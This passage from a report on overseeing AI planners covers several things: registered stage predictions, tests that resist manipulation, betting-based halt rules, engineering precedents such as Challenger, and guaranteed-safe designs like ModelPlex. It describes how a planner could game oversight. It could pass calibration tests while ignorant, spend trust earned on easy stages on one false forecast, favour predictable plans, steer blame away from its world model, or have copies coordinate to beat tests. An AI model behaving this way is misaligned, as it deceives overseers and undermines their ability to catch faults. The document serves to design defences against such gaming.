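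A forecaster can even build a good record while knowing nothing about the event being forecast. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, imagine such a forecaster, Bob, and a tester, Alice, who compares his average forecast with how often the event happens. Bob keeps a running total of his forecasts minus the results, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. He starts with a forecast of 50%, then forecasts 100% whenever the total is below zero and 0% whenever it is above zero. The total stays within 0.5 of zero whatever happens, so after 100 forecasts, Bob's average is within half a percentage point of the true frequency.

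Alice could do better by looking separately at the days when Bob said 100%, since he would be wrong on many of them. But Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who chooses partly at random can bring stated probabilities and actual frequencies as close together as he likes, for any sequence of events. Olszewski and Sandroni extended the problem to every test that rarely rejects an expert who knows the true probabilities and that uses only the results and forecasts made so far. An ignorant expert who knows how such a test works can almost always pass it.

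In this argument, the test is a game between Bob and nature. If Bob knew which random process nature was using, he could pass by reporting its probabilities. A theorem about two-player games then implies that a single randomised strategy passes against every process, so Bob does not need to know which one he faces.

The overseer can escape this result by giving up one of the two properties. It can demand a complete theory at the start, with a forecast for every situation that could arise. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) presents a test of this kind that ignorant experts cannot manipulate. The branches a planner registers supply a few of these forecasts. The water plan has too many routes to write out, but a world model that the overseer could query would contain them. For theories that an expert can learn from data, *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*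 (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) describes a simpler test, in which the expert must name a date by which it will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction. An uninformed expert cannot manipulate this test either.

The other option is to accept that the test will sometimes reject an expert who knows the truth. Stewart, an economist at the University of Toronto, shows that testing one expert generally becomes possible if the tester has prior beliefs and accepts a small risk of rejecting a knowledgeable expert. A minimum information requirement involves a similar tradeoff. An ignorant planner that must assign 90% probability to a range 20 litres per second wide has no strategy that passes regardless of the actual flow, since the flow could fall outside the range every time. But the overseer also rejects a planner that correctly says a stage has a 50% chance of success.

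### Competing planners

Forecasters are easier to test when there is more than one. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, suggest looking at all the occasions when one expert gives a 40% chance that unemployment will rise and another gives 30%. The true frequency cannot be both, so if the disagreement keeps recurring, at least one of them will fail. An expert who knows the true probabilities passes whatever the others do, while an ignorant expert competing against an informed one fails for all but a small set of possible truths, in a technical sense of "small".

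*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) uses a likelihood ratio to choose between two experts. The tester multiplies together the probabilities each expert gave to what actually happened and picks the expert with the larger product. There is a limit, fixed in advance, on how long an ignorant expert can keep up with an informed one while giving probabilities far from the truth.

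When several planners compete, as in Drexler's open agency, it would be unfair to compare them by how well each predicts its own plan, since some plans are easier to predict. Gneiting and Raftery note that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same situations. The overseer should therefore ask the losing planners to forecast the stages of the winning plan. Their forecasts also provide a demanding baseline for the winner's, because the losing planners have studied the same problem.

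The theorems guarantee less when no planner is informed. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test then selects the better of two ignorant planners. Feinberg and Stewart's stricter version usually rejects all but one of a group of ignorant experts, but it also rejects some informed ones, and experts can beat it by coordinating their random choices. Two copies of the same model might be able to do this. Even models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Before work began on Kaddour and colleagues' programming tasks, the three models predicted whether an attempt would succeed. They agreed in 87% of cases, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

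### When scores arrive too late

If demolishing the reservoir in stage 9 leaves the hospital short of water, a large penalty comes too late to help. A planner could also use the trust it gained from easy stages to win approval for one important false forecast. If it expects no later plans, a bad score may not deter it.

Scoring can help with a single irreversible step only if it has already trained the planner to report accurately or produced a record on similar work. The overseer can still check a prediction's wording, baseline and information content before the step, and can also compare planners. If one planner gives a 2% chance that pressure at the hospital will fall too low and another gives 40%, the overseer has a reason to investigate before the demolition, even without knowing which planner is right.

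### Forecasts that change the outcome

Scoring can also reward a planner for making the world easier to predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the result, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. Forecasts that do affect the result are called performative.

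*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so a higher forecast makes a run more likely. In the paper's formula, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published. The paper calls such forecasts fixed points.

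Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.09 for a forecast of 10%, 0.24 for 60% and 0.09 for 90%. The AI therefore has no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, which probably saves the bank, to the 90% forecast, which probably ruins it. It can lower its penalty further by announcing that a run is certain. The formula then gives a 94.6% chance of a run, and the expected penalty falls to 0.054. This forecast scores best, although it overstates the chance of a run and is the most harmful.

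Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best-scoring forecast is generally not a fixed point. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast has only limited influence, a specially designed scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as desired. No rule can do this in general for three or more outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in a model of yes-or-no forecasts. A forecast can be accurate and still cause harm, as the 90% forecast for the bank would.

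A planner can influence its result through people who read the forecast or through the plan itself. The overseer can limit the first by showing the crew only the hash. The second is a risk because a plan whose result is five times easier to predict has an expected interval penalty of about 5 instead of 25, so a planner rewarded for accuracy may prefer to close off several streets rather than attempt a repair with an uncertain outcome. The columnist Tim Harford, in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), quotes the author Carissa Véliz's remark that the only way to be sure where someone will be tomorrow is to force them to be there.

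Scoring the planner against a baseline removes the reward for choosing a plan that anyone could predict. But it also gives the planner an incentive to choose plans that the baseline predicts badly, which are often the ones the overseer understands least. It is safer for the overseer to choose between plans by their expected benefits and risks, without considering predictive accuracy, and to score the planner on its forecasts for work that other planners designed and that the planner cannot affect. The planner still has to register predictions for its own plan, and a wrong prediction still triggers the halt rule, but the planner earns no reward for picking a predictable plan.

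## When a deviation should stop the plan

A rule that halts the plan at every miss will stop most sound plans. If a plan has ten independent predictions with accurate 90% ranges, there is a 65% chance that at least one will miss. The stage 4 record is stricter, because failing any one of its four predictions holds back stage 5. Ten stages written that way, each with an 85% chance of passing, would interrupt a sound plan at least once about 80% of the time. The city may accept an interruption that takes two days of an engineer's time. But if an interruption leaves a street dug up for a month, the people in charge will probably start excusing deviations, and the rule will stop protecting anyone.

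### The cost of fewer false alarms

The simplest correction is to ask for wider ranges. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% over ten stages, the overseer divides 5% by ten and requires 99.5% ranges, a method called the Bonferroni correction. For the planner whose beliefs about the night flow follow a bell curve around 50 litres per second, the range widens from 40–60 to 33–67 litres per second.

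Wider ranges miss more faults. Suppose the leaks respond to pressure less than the planner thinks, so the flow centres on 60 instead of 50. The reading then falls outside 40 to 60 half the time, but outside 33 to 67 only 12% of the time. With the wider range, a plan with an error of this size at every stage has a 27% chance of getting through all ten stages.

### Betting against the planner

The overseer can do better by combining the evidence across stages, as if betting against the planner. Here, the planner has registered a 90% chance that each prediction will come true. Under the rival hypothesis, that chance is 50%.

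1. Start with an imaginary stake of 1.
2. After each miss, multiply it by 0.5 ÷ 0.1, which is 5.
3. After each hit, multiply it by 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56.
4. Halt the plan if the total reaches 20.

If the planner's 90% is accurate, the bet is fair. The stake grows fivefold one time in ten and shrinks to 0.56 of its size nine times in ten, so on average it stays the same. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a series of fair bets is unlikely to multiply a stake many times over. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains Ville's inequality with the example of doubling your money, which has at most a 50% chance of ever happening in a series of fair bets. By the same rule, the chance of ever reaching 20 times the stake is at most 1 in 20. A gambler who stops on reaching 20 times the stake still ends, on average, with no more than the original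 stake, and that average would be higher if the gambler got there more than one time in 20.

The overseer can therefore check the total after every stage without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%, however many stages there are. The results need not be independent, provided each prediction has a 90% chance of coming true given everything that has happened so far.

Two misses at the start bring the total to 25, which halts the plan. A hit followed by two misses brings it to 13.9, so the plan continues, but a third consecutive miss would halt it. The table compares rules over ten stages for a sound plan and for a mistaken one whose flows centre on 60.

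| Halt rule | Sound plan halted | Mistaken plan halted |
|---|---|---|
| Any miss of a 90% range | 65% | 99.9% |
| Any miss of a 99.5% range | 4.9% | 73% |
| Betting total reaches 20 | 2.5% | 79% |
| Betting total reaches 10 | 4.7% | 87% |

Ville's inequality is loose here because the total moves in large jumps and the plan is short, although *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls it "quite tight" in practice. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a tester who commits to a fixed number of stages can sometimes use a lower threshold and keep the same error rate. In this ten-stage plan, a threshold of 10 triggers a halt after a hit and two misses and keeps the rate of false halts below 5%. But the overseer could not rely on that figure after extending the plan to 15 stages.

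An overconfident planner will trigger more halts. If its 90% ranges contain the result only 79% of the time, like those of the best model in *QuantSightBench*, the total reaches 20 in about 16% of sound plans. The planner's overconfidence is partly to blame for those halts, but the city still loses a plan that might have worked.

In a long plan, early successes cause a worse problem by making later faults harder to detect. Five hits in a row shrink the total to 0.05. If the plan then becomes mistaken, perhaps because the work has moved to older pipes, the total reaches 20 only if the predictions at stages 6, 7, 8 and 9 all miss, which has a 6% chance of happening. The overseer can fix this by never letting the total fall below 1. Two misses in a row then halt the plan at any point, and the chance of catching the late fault rises to 63%. However, Ville's limit no longer applies, and the chance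 of a false halt over the whole plan rises from 2.5% to about 9%. That increase is probably worth accepting when the dangerous stages come last.

Researchers have built similar tests for AI agents. *E-valuator* (2025) keeps a running total based on the scores a separate verifier gives an agent as it works. The total grows when the scores look more like those of failed runs than of successful ones, as *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains. One version uses Ville's threshold. Another sets a lower threshold from a sample of past runs, which catches more failures but can exceed its promised false-alarm rate if the sample happens to be unrepresentative. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) describes a monitor that aborts hopeless runs early while limiting the share of would-be successes it stops across the whole series of checks. *Learn then Bet* (2026) builds the false-alarm limit into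 the monitor's training. All of these methods learn from earlier runs, but a city has only one water network, so its overseer has to get the rival's 50% from an engineer or a rule of thumb.

### Deviations that need an immediate halt

A running total suits ordinary misses in noisy quantities. Some observations should stop the work at once, whatever the total.

The clearest reason to stop is a broken invariant, such as the minimum pressure at the hospital. The plan should also stop if there are signs that somebody has altered a meter or done something other than the registered action, because later readings would no longer test the plan that the overseer approved. Very large deviations are another reason to stop. A night flow of 61 and one of 200 count the same in the bet, although 200 probably means that a main has burst. The overseer can set an outer range, say 20 to 90, and halt the plan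 after any single reading outside it.

A single miss can also be strong evidence of a particular fault. The neighbouring district's flow has a 2% chance of changing if the boundary valve is shut and a 90% chance if it is open. A change therefore multiplies the odds that the valve is open by 45, which is stronger evidence than two ordinary misses in a row provide against the planner.

### Finding the cause of a miss

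A night flow of 68 shows that something was wrong, but not what. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone, because the prediction also depends on the instruments and on many background assumptions. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or any of these could be wrong. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient from the symptoms and can't take the patient apart as a watchmaker would a watch.

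Blaming a background assumption is sometimes right. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. In 1846 they found that planet, Neptune. Urbain Le Verrier, who had calculated where to look, later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody found Vulcan, because this time Newton's theory was wrong. The two explanations had seemed equally plausible, and astronomers could tell which was right only by looking for the planets.

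An overseer needs a comparable check for each possible excuse.

| Possible cause of a night flow of 68 | Check |
|---|---|
| A valve jammed, so the pressure never fell | A crew measures the outlet pressure at every valve |
| The inlet meter reads too high | A crew fits a portable meter to the same pipe |
| A factory or fire crew drew water at night | Staff read the customer and hydrant meters |
| The pipes respond to pressure less than the planner thought | Engineers change the pressure slightly for one night and compare the flows |

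A stage may miss its prediction because a valve jammed, which is a local fault, or because the pipes respond differently than the planner expected. In the second case, the planner's world model is wrong, and so perhaps is every later stage that relies on it. The planner therefore has something to gain if investigators blame the valve, because the rest of its plan then goes unquestioned. It should suggest causes, since it may know more about the plan than anyone, but the overseer's staff should choose and carry out the checks, and also look for causes the planner did not mention.

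Software can do part of the search for what caused a deviation. In May 2005, the operators of NASA's Mars rover Opportunity noticed that it was moving less than expected. They could not see the ground properly, but they inferred that the rover was stuck in loose soil and planned an escape. *DiscoverHistory* (Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk, 2012) gives a simulated agent a procedure for this kind of reasoning. The agent keeps a history of what it has done, what it has seen and what it assumes has happened. When a new observation contradicts the history, the agent can add an event it did not see, remove an event it had assumed, or change what it assumed about a hidden starting condition. Each repair may create another contradiction, so the agent searches for the history that needs the fewest repairs.

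For example, the agent orders a rover to drive east, but the rover doesn't move. The agent removes the assumed move from its history. A sand pit would explain the failure, so the agent concludes that there was one at the rover's location from the start. It then makes a new plan based on that conclusion. On 25 random rover problems, the agent reached 78.7% of its goals, compared with 65.3% for a version that replanned without explaining the failure. On satellite problems, the figures were 76% and 52.5%.

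The agent may settle on a wrong explanation, because the history with the fewest repairs is not always the most likely one. It can drop that explanation later if new observations contradict it. It also considers only the events in its own model. Fritz describes a related difficulty, which is that nobody can list every condition an action needs to work. John McCarthy called this the qualification problem in 1977. When Molineaux and colleagues' agent finds no explanation at all, it discards its history and continues from the latest observation. That is reasonable for a simulated rover with goals to reach, but in a city's water network, a deviation that nobody can explain is one of the best reasons to stop.

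### Where a halted plan comes to rest

Stopping a plan partway has its own consequences. If the crew stops after stage 4 and restores the old pressure, the increase may open new leaks. If it leaves the valves alone, customers on high ground may have weak showers for weeks. Suppose stage 6 replaces a water main, and the whole district depends on a single old pipe for one night. Stopping that night because of a bad reading somewhere else could be the most dangerous choice, so the crew should connect a temporary pipe before it stops.

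Every stage needs a safe resting state, which the overseer approves before the stage begins. The record should describe the valve and pump settings, how long the network can stay that way, who will look after it, and what the meters should read in the meantime. Some verified control systems switch to a simple backup controller for the same purpose. If parts of a stage have no safe resting state nearby, the planner should keep them as short as possible and schedule them for when little else can go wrong.

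Before a stage that cannot be undone, the overseer should not be much reassured by a betting total below 20. That threshold limits how often sound plans are halted, but a plan can stay below it and still probably be mistaken. After a hit and two misses, for example, the total is 13.9, and an overseer who began 10% confident that the plan was mistaken should now be 61% confident.

The order of the stages also matters. If the water plan demolished the reservoir at stage 3, the betting rule would stop a mistaken plan before the demolition only 25% of the time, compared with 73% if the demolition came at stage 9. Even then, a mistaken plan would have a 27% chance of reaching the demolition, which is too high for a step that can't be undone, so the overseer should also set an entry test. If the demolition may go ahead only when at most one of the eight earlier predictions has failed, 81% of sound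 plans qualify but only 3.5% of mistaken ones.

These figures apply only if the earlier stages test what the demolition relies on. Eight forecasts about valves in quiet districts would not be enough. The planner should put informative, reversible stages first, such as the trial week with the reservoir's valves shut. It can sometimes split an irreversible stage too. For example, the crew could disconnect the reservoir and leave it standing through a summer before demolishing it.

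### The observational method in soil engineering

Civil engineers have long worked with predictions and prepared responses, because nobody knows exactly what is in the ground until somebody digs. Ralph Peck, an American soil engineer, set out the observational method in a lecture, *Advantages and Limitations of the Observational Method in Applied Soil Mechanics* (1969). O'Brien, Liew and colleagues, in *The Observational Method*, list its eight steps:

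1. Explore the site enough to learn the general nature of the ground.
2. Assess the most probable conditions and the most unfavourable ones conceivable.
3. Base the design on the most probable conditions.
4. Choose what to measure, and calculate the values to expect.
5. Calculate the same values for the most unfavourable conditions that fit the data.
6. Choose a response, in advance, to every foreseeable significant deviation.
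7. Measure, and evaluate the actual conditions.
8. Change the design to suit them.

Step 5 gives the engineers a rival hypothesis, because they know beforehand what the readings would look like if the ground were bad. Peck considered the prepared responses essential and thought that anyone who left them out was giving the method little more than "lip service".

Many projects now sort readings into green, amber and red. O'Brien and colleagues explain that instrument precision largely determines the green limit. The red limit must be far enough below the true danger level to give the crew time to respond. They also warn against limits that cause frequent false alarms. Eurocode 7, the European design code for groundworks, has explicitly allowed the method since 2004, provided the instruments and analysis are fast enough for how the ground might behave.

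Sometimes a failure could come too soon for any prepared response, as at Limehouse Basin in London, where a trial indicated that a temporary wall might fail within seven days. During tunnelling at Heathrow, one car park cracked badly after horizontal ground movements of only 5 to 10 millimetres. Two similar-looking car parks had gone through larger movements without significant damage, so a planner that based its prediction on them would have been badly wrong.

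Peck's third step has changed with experience. O'Brien and colleagues recommend starting with a more cautious design than the most probable conditions would justify, then relaxing it as readings come in. The team makes changes at fixed "verification points", where an independent checker joins them and agrees to each change only if the analysis indicates that later stages will stay within the limits. An overseer could treat a planner the same way, starting with small pressure cuts and allowing larger ones as the planner's predictions succeed.

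### Starting a nuclear reactor

When operators start a reactor, they compare one prediction with one result. They withdraw control rods, which absorb neutrons, until the chain reaction just sustains itself and the reactor is critical. According to *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*, a US Department of Energy training text, the reactor becomes critical at only one rod position for a given set of conditions and the normal withdrawal order. Engineers calculate that position beforehand from the temperature, the state of the fuel and the amount of xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons and builds up after a shutdown before decaying away. Peters (2022), in *Methodology for Accurately Predicating the Estimated Critical Rod Positions for Hot Startups*, compares five predicted rod heights with the actual heights at the University of Missouri's research reactor, and all five agree to within 1%.

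The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standard specifications for boiling-water reactors allow measured and predicted reactivity to differ by up to 1%. Reactivity is a measure of how far the reactor is from criticality. At Washington Nuclear Project 2, engineers converted the plant's tolerance for start-ups into an earliest and a latest acceptable position for the control rods. If the reactor became critical before the earliest position, the crew had to put the rods back in reverse order and keep the reactor shut down until somebody had explained the difference.

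Washington Public Power Supply System's *NRC Inspection Report 96-16, Additional Information* (1996) describes how, on 27 June 1996, a reactor became critical at step 8-3 of the control rod withdrawal sequence, before the earliest acceptable position, step 11-12. The prediction was wrong because new software offered two ways of treating xenon, and the default ignored its decay while the reactor was off. The engineer who made the estimate found it odd and asked for checks. Three calculations agreed with one another, but all three used the default. A colleague's rough estimate of the xenon did not fit, and he recommended looking further, but staff went back to repeating the original method. The plant's review board concluded that people had tried to show that the estimate was right instead of asking what could be wrong with the software.

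The crew followed the halt rule too literally. Shortly before 7 a.m., a supervisor realised the reactor was nearly critical with four pages of the sequence still to go before the earliest acceptable position, and stopped the rods. The rule required a shutdown only once the reactor was critical. After talking to the shift manager, the supervisor had the crew continue so they could record the usual readings. The reactor became critical at 7:05 and the crew began shutting it down at 7:12. The plant then rewrote the rule so that crews must stop as soon as they expect to miss the band. Brockman (1996), in *NRC Inspection Report 50-397/96-16 and Notice of Violation*, found several breaches of procedure and thought staff had been reluctant to raise serious problems with senior managers.

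The operator moving the rods did not know the earliest acceptable position. Industry guidance recommended keeping it from operators, much as an overseer might show a crew only the hash of a prediction. The adviser sitting beside the operator had put the memo in a desk and could not remember the figure. Neither could see that the prediction was failing, and the plant later decided to give operators the acceptable range. If an overseer hides a prediction from the crew, someone else has to compare the readings with it during the work.

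The restart was more careful. Engineers found the wrong setting and recalculated the position with two different programs, whose results agreed. A plant committee reviewed the new estimate and the rule changes before approving the restart, and the NRC recorded that the reactor restarted on 29 June.

### Challenger and the acceptance of deviations

NASA kept flying the space shuttle for years without correcting the cause of a repeated deviation. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the design assumed that hot gas would not damage them. After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one ring by more than a millimetre. Tests indicated that a ring could lose more than that and still seal, so flights continued, and more erosion followed. In 1985, gas burned through the main ring in one joint and damaged the backup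 ring behind it. The manager responsible for the boosters then imposed a formal constraint on further launches but regularly waived it, according to the presidential commission that later investigated.

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised against launching Challenger the next morning because the cold might stiffen the O-rings that sealed the booster joints. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. A joint failed, the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven people aboard died.

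In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that managers mostly followed the rules, and she rejects the idea that they knowingly broke them to keep to a schedule. Each time damage appeared, people acknowledged the risk, studied the evidence, formally accepted the risk and launched. When the shuttle came back safely, the decision seemed correct, and the accepted damage became the standard for judging the next case. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

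In effect, the prediction of no damage failed in 1981, and reviewers replaced it with a looser one after seeing the result. They then loosened it again. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, objected to the claim that a ring eroded a third of the way through still had a safety factor of three. He argued that a bridge meant to carry a load without damage has no safety factor if that load cracks a beam a third of the way through.

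### Who may lift a halt

A halt rule therefore needs equally firm rules for starting again. For the water plan, they might be:

1. The planner can suggest causes and remedies, but it has no vote. Neither does anyone whose deadline or pay depends on continuing.
2. The people who lift the halt are not the people who approved the stage.
3. Anyone who wants to continue has to show that it is safe. If the evidence is unclear, the plan stays in its resting state.
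4. The overseer's own staff have to confirm the cause and see that somebody has corrected it. If they cannot find a cause, the rest of the plan needs a new approval that counts the miss against the planner.
5. The planner registers a new prediction that would probably fail if the accepted explanation were wrong.
6. Permission covers one stage. If the same kind of deviation happens again, the decision goes to more senior people, who see every earlier case beside the original prediction.

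The planner may amend a prediction before a stage begins, but lifting a halt does not change a prediction that has already failed or reset the betting total. A miss can count as an untested stage only if an exception recorded beforehand applies, such as heavy use of the hydrants. Suppose stages 1 to 3 went as predicted, stage 4 missed because of the jammed valve, and the repair in stage 4b brought the flow back into range. If the total is never allowed to fall below 1, it stands at 2.8 when stage 5 begins. One more miss would raise it to 13.9, and another immediately after that would halt the plan again.

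## Stage predictions in designs that seek safety guarantees

A halt rule can act only after a stage has produced a bad reading. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs that aim to establish that an AI system's actions are safe before it takes them, by calculating their effects from an explicit model of the world. These designs also need predictions, because errors in the model can make the calculation wrong, and comparing predictions with observations can reveal those errors.

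### The three parts and what they guarantee

A guaranteed-safe design has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, ideally with a proof, or at least with a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

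For the water plan, the world model could cover the city's pipes, valves and tanks, and a range of possible customer demand. The specification might require the probability of pressure at the hospital ever falling below 15 metres to be less than 1 in 10,000. The planner would have to supply a proof that its ten stages stay within that limit. Finding the proof might take a very capable system, but checking it is much easier. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof, so the overseer can rely on it without trusting the planner. Dalrymple thanks Drexler for the open agency model, which had already separated specifying a problem, solving it and checking the solution.

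The paper ranks world models by how much safety each kind would provide. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of physics rank higher still. One design can mix these kinds. That would suit a water network, where engineers understand valves much better than how customers behave.

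However good the proof, it concerns the model. If the city's map shows a valve as shut and someone has left it open, the proof remains valid and the hospital can still lose its water. Dalrymple and colleagues put a number on this gap. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the world model is wrong at each step with probability at most ε. The system should then meet its specification in the real world with probability at least:

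(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an ε of 0.01 and ten stages, this is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The true figure may be higher, since an error in the model does not always lead to harm. Multiplying assumes that the 1% limit holds at each stage given that the model was right at all the earlier ones. Without that assumption, the overseer can instead add the ten risks to get 10%, which leaves 90%.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. A controller that adjusts valves every 15 minutes takes 672 steps in a week, so an ε of 0.01 would leave a guarantee of only 0.1% for the week. A 90% guarantee would require the model to be wrong at no more than about one step in 6,400.

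The overseer has to estimate ε from experience with the model, because the proof does not supply it. If the model has matched reality in 299 consecutive comparisons, the overseer can reject an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. A ten-stage plan provides far too few comparisons for this, and comparisons from valve changes would be weak evidence of how well the model predicts a demolition.

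### Where predictions enter

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the AI system while it runs for signs that the world model is inaccurate. If observations contradict the model's predictions, the system hands control to a trusted backup. Switching the AI off may be dangerous if, for example, it is controlling a moving car, so the backup must be able to bring the system to a safe state.

They also suggest approving a system for a limited time. If the verifier doesn't approve it again when the time runs out, operations shut down or move to a safe mode. This makes the proof easier, because it has to cover only a short period. It also creates something close to a stage, with a fixed point at which people can compare the model with what happened, before letting the system continue.

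The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has a programme to develop such designs, Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) proposes checking incoming data against the model, "especially the propositions claimed about it in a safety proof". For example, if the proof for stage 4 assumes that every boundary valve is shut, the monitor should watch for flow across the boundary.

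This focuses on the errors most likely to undermine the proof. But a monitor that checked nothing else would share a weakness with PLANEX, the program that supervised the Stanford robot and ignored facts the rest of its plan did not need. An error about a distant district might not affect the proof for stage 4, but it would still give reason to doubt the model.

The thesis also gives a general form for the claims that a proof should establish. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

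for every θ in Θ: l(θ) ≤ P(B at time t₁ | A at time t₀) ≤ u(θ)

In words, if condition A holds at one time, the probability that condition B holds at a later time lies between two limits for all circumstances θ in an agreed set Θ. Much of the stage 4 prediction could take this form.

| Symbol | Meaning | In stage 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A, t₀ | What holds at the start | Night flow is 72 to 78 litres per second and the boundary valves are shut |
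| B, t₁ | What should hold later | Average night flow is 40 to 60 by the end of the ninth night after the change |
| θ | Circumstances that may vary | The season, or how many residents are away |
| l, u | Lowest and highest probability | 90% and 100% |

The planner's prediction was for one week under particular circumstances, whereas the certificate has to hold for all the circumstances in the set. The certificate is also about the actual flow rather than a meter reading, so the overseer still has to specify an instrument and allow for its errors. The betting rule for halting a plan works without changes. If the true probability is above the certified minimum of 90%, the imaginary stake shrinks on average, so the limit on false alarms still holds.

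Some certified claims can't be tested so directly. ARIA's thesis gives an example of a safety specification that sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance that the AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Nobody can observe both what happened with the controller and what would have happened without it. Even if such harm were always visible, the overseer would need about 30,000 harmless runs to support that limit with 95% confidence. The overseer can instead test the model behind the claim by having it predict common events, such as next week's night flow. Accurate predictions would support the model's account of ordinary conditions, but might provide little evidence about the rare conditions in which people get hurt.

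### Checks derived from a proof

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a way to work out exactly what a monitor should check. Its running example is a water tank that must not overflow. A controller measures the level from time to time and sets the net flow, which is positive when the tank is filling and negative when it is draining.

Let x be the current level, m the maximum, and T the longest time between two measurements. In the model, the controller may choose any flow between −1 litre per second and (m − x) ÷ T. Suppose the tank holds 100 litres and contains 94, and the controller measures the level at least every 10 seconds. The controller can then add at most 0.6 litres per second. After 10 seconds at that rate, the tank would be full and the controller would have to stop filling. The same reasoning applies at every measurement, so the model tank never overflows.

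A real tank may have a sticking valve, or controller software that doesn't follow the model. Checking whether the tank has overflowed would detect the problem too late. ModelPlex instead compares each measurement with the previous one and checks whether the model could have produced the change:

1. Engineers state the question as a logical formula, which is true if at least one run of the model leads from the old measurements to the new ones.
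2. This formula contains loops, free choices and differential equations, so a computer could not evaluate it quickly enough during operation. A theorem prover therefore works out, in advance, a simpler arithmetic formula that implies it.
3. While the tank is running, the monitor puts the measurements into the arithmetic formula.

For the tank, the formula requires that the flow was within its limits, no more than T seconds passed, the level was never negative, and the new level equals the old level plus flow times time. If the measurements satisfy the formula, the earlier safety proof covers the new state. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies the method to a safety model for self-driving cars and describes the new state as inheriting the proof.

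ModelPlex produces three monitors, which act at different moments:

- The controller monitor checks a command before it takes effect. At a level of 94 litres, it would reject a flow of 0.7 litres per second and substitute an action already known to be safe, such as closing the inlet.
- The prediction monitor allows for a limited difference between the model and reality. Suppose the actual flow can exceed the command by up to 0.2 litres per second. A command of 0.5 could then bring the level to 101, so the safe action takes over. A command of 0.3 could bring it only to 99.
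- The model monitor checks the next measurement. After ten seconds at 0.3, the model predicts 97 litres, with an allowance of 2 litres either way. A level of 99.5 fails the check, although the tank has not overflowed.

The last case resembles a night flow of 68 after stage 4. Nothing terrible has happened, but the account of how the system works is wrong. A monitor that checked only for overflow would have missed the error.

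The method depends on the figure of 0.2, which somebody has to choose. If a broken valve lets in 0.4 litres per second more than the controller ordered, the command of 0.3 can raise the level to 101 before the next measurement. The model monitor will detect the fault only after the tank has overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no safety guarantee is possible if the real system can differ from the model without limit.

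Later work takes the method closer to real machines. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends it to systems that sensors can only partly observe. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) turns verified models into controllers and monitors that run on ordinary robot hardware. Safety then depends on whether the physical surroundings behave as the model describes, and the monitors check this during operation. A city's water network would be much harder to model, because no simple equation describes its leaks as well as "flow times time" describes a tank.

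### Acting only when a backup can still recover

ModelPlex needs a safe fallback that engineers have verified in advance. So does the Simplex architecture, an older design in which an unverified controller does most of the work and a verified backup takes over when danger is near. Verifying the backup can be difficult for a complicated system. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking each backup plan just before it might be needed:

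1. The main controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller adds a series of commands to follow it, ending in a state that the system can safely stay in, such as a car parked at the roadside.
3. A decision module uses a model of the system to simulate the whole series. If the model includes uncertainty, the module calculates all the states that the system might reach.
4. If every one of them is safe, the system carries out the first command and the module stores the rest. If any is unsafe, or if the calculation takes too long, the system follows the series stored on an earlier round.

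The system starts with a safe series in storage, and only another safe series can replace it, so by induction it always has one, even if both controllers are faulty. A module that rejected everything would be just as safe but useless, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the main controller keeps full control if a backup could always recover from its commands and the other two parts do their jobs as well as possible.

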